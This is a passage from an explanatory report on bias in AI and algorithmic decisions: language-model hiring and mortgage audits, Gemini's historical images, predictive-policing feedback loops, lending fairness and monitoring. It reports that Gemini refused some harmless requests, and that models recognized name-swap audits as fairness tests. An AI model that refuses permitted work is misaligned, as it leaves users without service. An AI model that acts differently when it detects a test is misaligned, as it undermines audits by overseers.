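Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 95% on popular fairness tests but seldom exceeded 75% on the new measures. The older tests couldn't detect this weakness, because 32 of the 37 they reviewed give higher scores to models that treat all groups alike. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

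Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Telling a model to pay more attention to differences made it draw distinctions where it shouldn't.

The normative scores need more caution than the descriptive ones. One set contains questions about whether there should be a greater effort to bring particular groups into an occupation, and people who oppose affirmative action would reject some of the answers scored as correct. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose and generally not to average across them.

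### Gemini's images of history

The same problem appeared publicly in February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot gained a feature for creating images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that it produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to show White people. Google stopped Gemini from creating images of people within about three weeks of the launch.

Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

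The original aim was reasonable. No single ethnicity is correct for a picture of someone walking a dog, and an image model that always drew the most common type of person would overrepresent that type relative to the human record. But a request for German soldiers in the Second World War refers to a particular group at a particular time, so the same correction made the picture false.

### Audits of models that judge job applicants

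Employers now use language models to screen applicants. Auditors have tested these models for discrimination by submitting identical applications under different names, a method from labor economics. In one labor economics experiment, human recruiters received over 83,000 applications and were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this type of experiment with 14 language models. For each of about 6,000 real American job advertisements, they made four pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The model had to answer yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. A second comparison varied the candidates' sex. The table shows the gaps for four of the models in percentage points.

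| Model | White names minus Black names | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5, from 2023, favored White candidates by about as much as the human recruiters did. No model released since then significantly favored White names or men. Most favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama 3.1 8B), and women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). The gaps for GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, are too small to distinguish from chance.

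Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed the models past neutrality and then brought some of them back. They didn't test this, but it is plausible because the raw text probably favors White names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also reports a preference for women, which appeared in nearly all of the 22 models evaluated across 70 professions. Employers can't treat such preferences as legally safe, because American law also protects men and White applicants from disparate treatment.

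A model that shows little bias in a simple test can show more in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with hiring tests in which models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little bias. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates, although every version of the prompt told the model not to discriminate.

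Removing names didn't eliminate the bias, because models could infer race from a college such as Morehouse, where most students are Black. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't help either, because it gave neutral-sounding justifications for biased decisions.

The direction can also depend on what the model has to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Estimates for men were higher in every model, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from adjectives and phrases the researchers added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for a third to three fifths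 of the gap.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that six models gave women lower scores when a job advertisement used stereotypically masculine language. Coded exclusionary language in the advertisement lowered the scores of non-White candidates.

### Mortgages, and a test of newer models

The largest gap in these audits concerned neighborhoods, and it harmed minority applicants. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Four small open models received each application twice, once with its real neighborhood and once with a mostly White neighborhood in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions, and the two neighborhoods had similar incomes relative to the metropolitan area.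 The prompt stated the neighborhood's minority percentage but not the applicant's race.

Three of the models denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often in most comparisons. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applications listed a White neighborhood. The fourth model, from Mistral, made almost the same decisions for both versions. But when it denied both, it usually gave more reasons for denying the minority version, so those applicants could have more to fix before reapplying.

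Real lenders had turned down all of these applications, so the results don't show how large the gap would be among typical applicants. Still, Llama 3.1 8B is the model with the strongest preference for Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test. A lender that relied on the hiring result would have misjudged how the model treats mortgage applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer and larger models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models rated Black names about 0.05 points higher than White names, and the two groups' shortlisting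 rates differed by 0.2 percentage points. Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about as much as any effect of race or sex.

When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. This kind of audit reveals little about how a model treats real applicants, who never have identical résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applications also varied in quality, and the models rarely identified these requests as tests unless the question suggested it.

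This is the best evidence here that current leading models respond little to names. But it rests on only 12 basic applications in each field and could have missed small penalties in the lending and triage rankings. It also doesn't cover other signals of race, such as dialect or the percentage of minority residents in a neighborhood.

### What developers do about it now

Developers try to correct these associations before, during and after training. One method is to filter the training text with lists of forbidden words. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such lists remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities, including discussions of sexual health among gay and transgender people. Stanford University (2025) reports that researchers criticize companies for relying too much on simplistic filtering.

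Developers also train models on human feedback about their answers. The encyclopedia cites a 2024 study in which this training hid racist associations with African American dialect without removing them. The recent hiring audits suggest that later training has worked better against bias based on names, but they don't show whether the problem with dialect remains.

A company that buys a model can usually change only the instructions it gives the model, and these are unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues tested three instructions, including an explicit one to ignore neighborhood demographics. None consistently reduced the disparities, and some made them worse. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy mortgages from American lenders, now require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems.

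Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal calculations. As a model reads an application, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *v*. The researchers compared the average lists for Black and White names, or for men and women, to find a direction *u* that separates the two groups. They then replaced each *v* with

*v* + (*b* − *v*·*u*)*u*,

where *v*·*u* measures how far the list points in that direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averaged 3 and the other 1, every applicant would get a 2. This resembles Pope and Sydnor's averaging method for lending models.

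The method cut most gaps to below 1 percentage point and all of them to below 2.5. It worked in realistic settings and when the model could infer race only from a college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a percent in two models and by 1% to 3.7% in others. Gonen and Goldberg's results are a reason to check whether information about race or sex remains elsewhere in the model. But Karvonen and Marks measured the hiring decisions themselves, which is a stronger test than measuring the direction they removed.

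The edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of commercial models generally don't have. A developer would also need to decide when to apply it. Hiding an applicant's sex helps when a model is used to choose whom to interview, but the same edit could interfere with answering a question about which occupations employ mostly women.

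## Changing how predictions are used, and watching their effects

An organization that can't change how a model works can still change how it uses the predictions. A court can offer help to a defendant with a high risk score, and a lender can find other ways to serve the people its model rejects. These remedies also suit models that are already accurate, like the lender's, because they don't depend on fixing the model.

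### Answering risk with support

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) argues that fixing the model can't remove racial disparity from crime prediction. All prediction assumes that the future will repeat the past unless someone intervenes. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate model will predict more arrests of Black people, and so will a judge who relies on experience. Deleting inputs or equalizing outputs makes the predictions less faithful to the data, and going back to judges' intuition makes the disparity harder to see.

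Mayson would instead change the response to a high score. Blame can justify punishment, but risk is only an estimate of what will happen if nothing changes, so the right response is whatever lowers the risk with the least burden on everyone. There is little evidence on what works for individuals, so help with housing, work, drug treatment or a suspended driver's license may lower risk as well as electronic monitoring does. Some errors would also do less damage, because a defendant wrongly rated as dangerous would be offered help.

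One of Mayson's examples is a federal court program in eastern Pennsylvania for people leaving prison with a medium to high risk of violent reoffending. The judges ask participants what they need, and a team helps them get it. Over eleven years, 15% of participants had a new arrest or lost their parole, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the program. The figures come from the program's own report, and people who join may be more motivated than those who don't.

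Mayson also warns about "focused deterrence", in which police pick out the people most likely to be involved in violence, promise them support and threaten them with heavier punishment for small offenses. In practice, the support tends to be neglected.

### When the decision can only be yes or no

Some decisions that seem to be yes-or-no choices have other options. New York City's Supervised Release program frees defendants who would otherwise wait in jail and gives them a caseworker and text reminders of court dates. In the summer of 2018, court appearance rates were between 85% and 92% in every borough. Mayson accepts detention for the few people who pose an acute threat.

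Errors can still do harm when predictions are used to offer support, because the model can miss people who need it. The hospital's care program offered only help, but its software did harm by leaving out sick Black patients. Offering support also can't replace the decision about who gets a single job or a donated kidney.

A loan is a harder case. The lender must approve or refuse, but it can try to improve an applicant's odds first. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit and a default loses it 4. A loan to a low saver with a 50% chance of repaying then loses 1.5 units on average. Coaching or flexible payments would have to raise that chance to 80% for the lender to break even. At 70%, it would still lose half a unit per loan on average. Whether the borrowers would gain depends on how much a default harms them.

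### What a loan does to the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied how fairness rules change a group's average credit score. In their simulations, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. For someone whose chance of repaying is *p*, a loan changes the score on average by

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*).

This is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. A high saver gains 52.5 points on average, and a low saver loses 37.5.

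Under demographic parity, 200 more low savers in B get loans. The 100 who repay gain 7,500 points in total, and the 100 who default lose 15,000. The net loss averages 7.5 points across all 1,000 people in B. The table shows the average change across each whole group, assuming that people without loans keep the same score.

| Rule, with 1,000 loans | Group A | Group B | A's gain minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
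| High savers only | +36.8 | +15.8 | 21.0 |
| Equal opportunity | +26.8 | +8.6 | 18.2 |
| Demographic parity | +26.3 | +8.3 | 18.0 |

B's average still rises under demographic parity because its 300 high savers gain so much, but it rises only about half as much as it would without a fairness rule. Liu and colleagues call this *relative harm*. *Active harm*, a fall in the group's average, would start once the lender had approved more than 420 of B's low savers, bringing approvals to 72% of the whole group. Demographic parity slows the growth of the gap between the groups, but both end up with lower scores than under the original rule.

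Using real credit scores from 2003, Liu and colleagues found that demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned. It didn't when a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, presumably because such a cautious lender approves fewer people in every group. Equal opportunity didn't lower the average score in either case. They also proved that a lender that only maximizes profit can't lower a group's average score, as long as it requires a higher chance of repayment than borrowers need for a loan to raise their expected score. Fairness rules help more often when the lender underestimates a group, as it would after misfiling B's repayments.

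The result depends on the assumed gains and losses. If a default lowered a credit score by 75 points instead of 150, B's low savers would break even. Credit scores also don't measure much of what matters to borrowers, such as having a home or losing one. But the calculation is a good reason not to assume that more loans help the group that gets them.

Later researchers have tried to build long-run effects into training. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the chance of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user sets. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that such methods estimate a model's later effects from what happened to people after earlier decisions. A lender that has always refused people with low savings has no records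 of what happens when they receive loans.

### Credit programs for excluded groups

A special credit program sets easier terms for people whom a lender's usual standards exclude. With the numbers above, the lender needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even, but borrowers gain on average when the chance is above 67%. Between those figures, a loan loses the lender money but helps the borrower on average, so these are probably the borrowers a subsidized program should serve. Liu and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which a bank decides how much profit to give up and then chooses the loan rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score.

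B's low savers repay 50% of the time, which is below that range. A program for them would have to include support that raises their chance of repaying, or use better data to find those who are likely to repay. If the lender could use rent records to identify the 350 who repay 85% of the time, those borrowers would gain an average of about 41 points, and the lender would make a profit without a subsidy.

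The case for a program is stronger if the old records are wrong. Cooper and Abrams point out that redlining marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters. Lending to people like them can be sound business, and their repayments would give the lender labels it never had.

For-profit lenders in the United States can no longer choose participants by race or sex. They could still open a program to all low savers. If the lender in the example did this and chose among them by lottery, 70% of the loans would go to B.

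### Why patrols keep returning to the same places

Using a model can also distort the data an organization collects next. For example, police record more crime in the places they patrol most.

Lum and Isaac (2016) studied this in *To predict and serve?*, using drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived from a national health survey and compared the result with police records. Drug use was fairly even across the city, but two mostly poor and non-White areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor, on the police data for every day of 2011. Police following its predictions would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if officers found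 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As this extra crime entered the records, the predictions for the targeted places rose further and further above the rest.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with a model of one officer and two neighborhoods, here called North and South.

1. Each neighborhood starts with some crimes on record.
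2. Each day the officer picks a neighborhood at random, with odds that match its share of the recorded crimes.
3. If the officer sees a crime there, it goes into the records. Nobody records crime in the other neighborhood.
4. The new records set the odds for the next day.

With *n* for crimes on record and λ for the true crime rate, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from North is

*n*_N λ_N ÷ (*n*_N λ_N + *n*_S λ_S).

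North's share of new crime records should be λ_N ÷ (λ_N + λ_S), where λ_N and λ_S are the true crime rates in North and South. Old records distort this share because they determine where patrols go. Suppose both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, but North has 90 of the 100 crimes on record. On average, 90% of new records will also come from North, so the patrols don't tend to return to an even split. If the true rates are 10% in North and 11% in South, the model eventually sends every patrol to South.

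Ensign and colleagues simulated this with figures from Oakland, dividing patrols between the two neighborhoods with the most recorded crime. The one with more crime on record should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error without removing it.

Their remedy filters the algorithm's data without changing the algorithm. If police spend 90% of their time in North and 10% in South, the department discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover in North and 10% of those they discover in South. Both neighborhoods then contribute records in proportion to their true crime rates. In simulations with this filter, PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the correct split. The remedy assumes that officers and residents notice and report crime equally well everywhere, which arrest data give good reason to doubt.

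PredPol's defenders objected that the software doesn't predict drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights data group HRDAG, Lum replied that drug crime was useful because health surveys offer an independent check, and that the argument applies to any police records. The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study didn't use predictions PredPol had made for real police forces. The Markup analyzed such predictions and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods.

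The best evidence on the other side is a randomized trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared days when officers patrolled places chosen by an algorithm with days when police analysts chose the places. The racial makeup of arrests didn't differ significantly. There were about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas, but there was also more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

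Brantingham and Mohler helped develop the algorithm, but random assignment makes the trial stronger evidence than a simulation. But its scope was narrower. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car theft, which depend less on where police patrol than drug arrests do. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had biases of their own. And because the two methods alternated in the same places, the trial couldn't reveal a slow drift in the records both used. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted for forecasts based on arrests or discretionary crimes.

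### Rejection by many employers at once

Feedback can build up inside one organization, but another problem is visible only across many organizations that use the same vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by a company called pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average, and employers usually rejected the rest.

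Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 90%, which is above the four-fifths warning line. But when the researchers tested each job separately, about 11% of the jobs with enough data fell below the line for Black applicants by more than chance would explain. Those jobs received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The equivalent share for Asian applicants was 15%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* estimates that 40,000 more applications from these two groups would have advanced if the models had recommended them as often as the most favored group.

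Pooling can hide such gaps because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the model for one job recommends 90% of Black applicants and 70% of White applicants, and the model for another job recommends 40% and 70%. If equal numbers apply to each job, the pooled recommendation rate for Black applicants is 93% of the rate for White applicants, but for the second job it is only 57%. New York City's guidance for auditing hiring algorithms appears to call for pooling, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

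The games included no obvious information about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so the figures could differ for the rest.

The study also found that the same people kept being rejected. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that 10% of people who applied for four jobs got no recommendations. Of those who applied for ten, 4% got none. If each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, these shares would be about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some jobs are harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than their own baseline predicted. One reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results for 330 days and reused them. Another is that 42 of its models served more than one company.

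Some repeated rejection is reasonable, since a weak candidate for one job may be weak for similar ones. To check for repeated rejection, the researchers had pymetrics run its models on 1,000 applicants for every applicable job. No applicant was rejected for every job, but applicants would need to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

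In an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to large American companies, rejections looked independent. The applicants were fictitious and probably differed less in quality than real ones, so the comparison may exaggerate how unusual the pymetrics pattern is. Still, vendors or regulators have to look for this problem, because an employer can't see it in its own data.

### When to leave a model unused

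An organization has good reason not to deploy a model in any of these cases:

- Nobody has a trustworthy record of the outcome, even for a sample. Mayson argues that without data that fairly represent serious crime, there is no basis for predicting it, and that predicting "any arrest" instead is unacceptable.
- In a trial, the model does no better than the present procedure, or does better only by burdening a group more.
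- A wrong decision does serious harm before anyone can appeal, as it did to Dutch parents.
- The model's own decisions will produce most of its future data, and no independent source can check them.
- Nobody has both the information to notice a failure and the authority to stop the model.

Leaving a model unused has drawbacks too, as Amsterdam's return to its biased caseworkers shows. A fair evaluation compares the model with whatever would replace it, which could be a person, a simple rule, a lottery or an offer of help to everyone.

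### What to watch after release

Testing a model before release isn't enough, because the people it judges change. The 2024 survey gives the example of loan applicants, whose profile can shift with the economy or with who chooses to apply. For the lender, a reasonable schedule would be:

| What to measure, by group | How often | Reason to change the model or its use | Reason to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
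| Applicants' savings | Monthly | The mix no longer resembles the training data | Many applicants are of a type the model has never been tested on |
| Approval rates for each branch and type of loan | Monthly | The gap exceeds the one the lender chose to accept | The gap comes from a fault that is still affecting decisions |
| Missed payments, then defaults, at each score | Monthly, then quarterly | People with equal scores repay at different rates in A and B | Approved borrowers in either group repay less than 80% of the time |
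| Borrowers' credit scores and home losses | Yearly | A group gains much less from its loans than expected | Loans leave a group's borrowers worse off on average |
| Repayment by a random sample of people the model would reject | Yearly | They repay more often than predicted | They repay at least 80% of the time, so the model is turning away good borrowers |
| Appeals and complaints | Weekly | The same error recurs | People are suffering harm that the lender can't quickly reverse |

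The lender's current rule already fails the four-fifths test, so an alarm set at that level would go off on the first day. Before release, the lender should write down what gap it accepts and why, and after release it should check for departures from that gap.

The right interval also depends on how fast evidence arrives. If repayment among B's high savers fell from 90% to 81%, 30 loans wouldn't be enough to distinguish the fall from bad luck, but 300 would. Defaults can take a year or two to appear, so the lender should start with missed payments. Lending to a random sample of 100 low savers would show their repayment rate to within about 10 points, but roughly half would default and the lender would lose about 150 units, so it should keep those loans small.

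Checking many jobs or branches separately produces false alarms. In the hiring study, 136 of 772 jobs fell below the line for Black applicants on an ordinary significance test, but only 82 did after a correction for the number of tests. A first failure should start an investigation, and repeated or severe failures should lead to action.

All of these checks need data on group membership. Banks and colleagues note that the US government has withdrawn guidance that urged schools to gather and analyze racial data on discipline, another sign that it is backing away from collecting such data.

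Before release, the lender should also name a person who can halt the model without asking the team that built it, and keep trained loan officers ready to take over. Without those officers, halting the model would stop all lending, so managers would be reluctant to do it.
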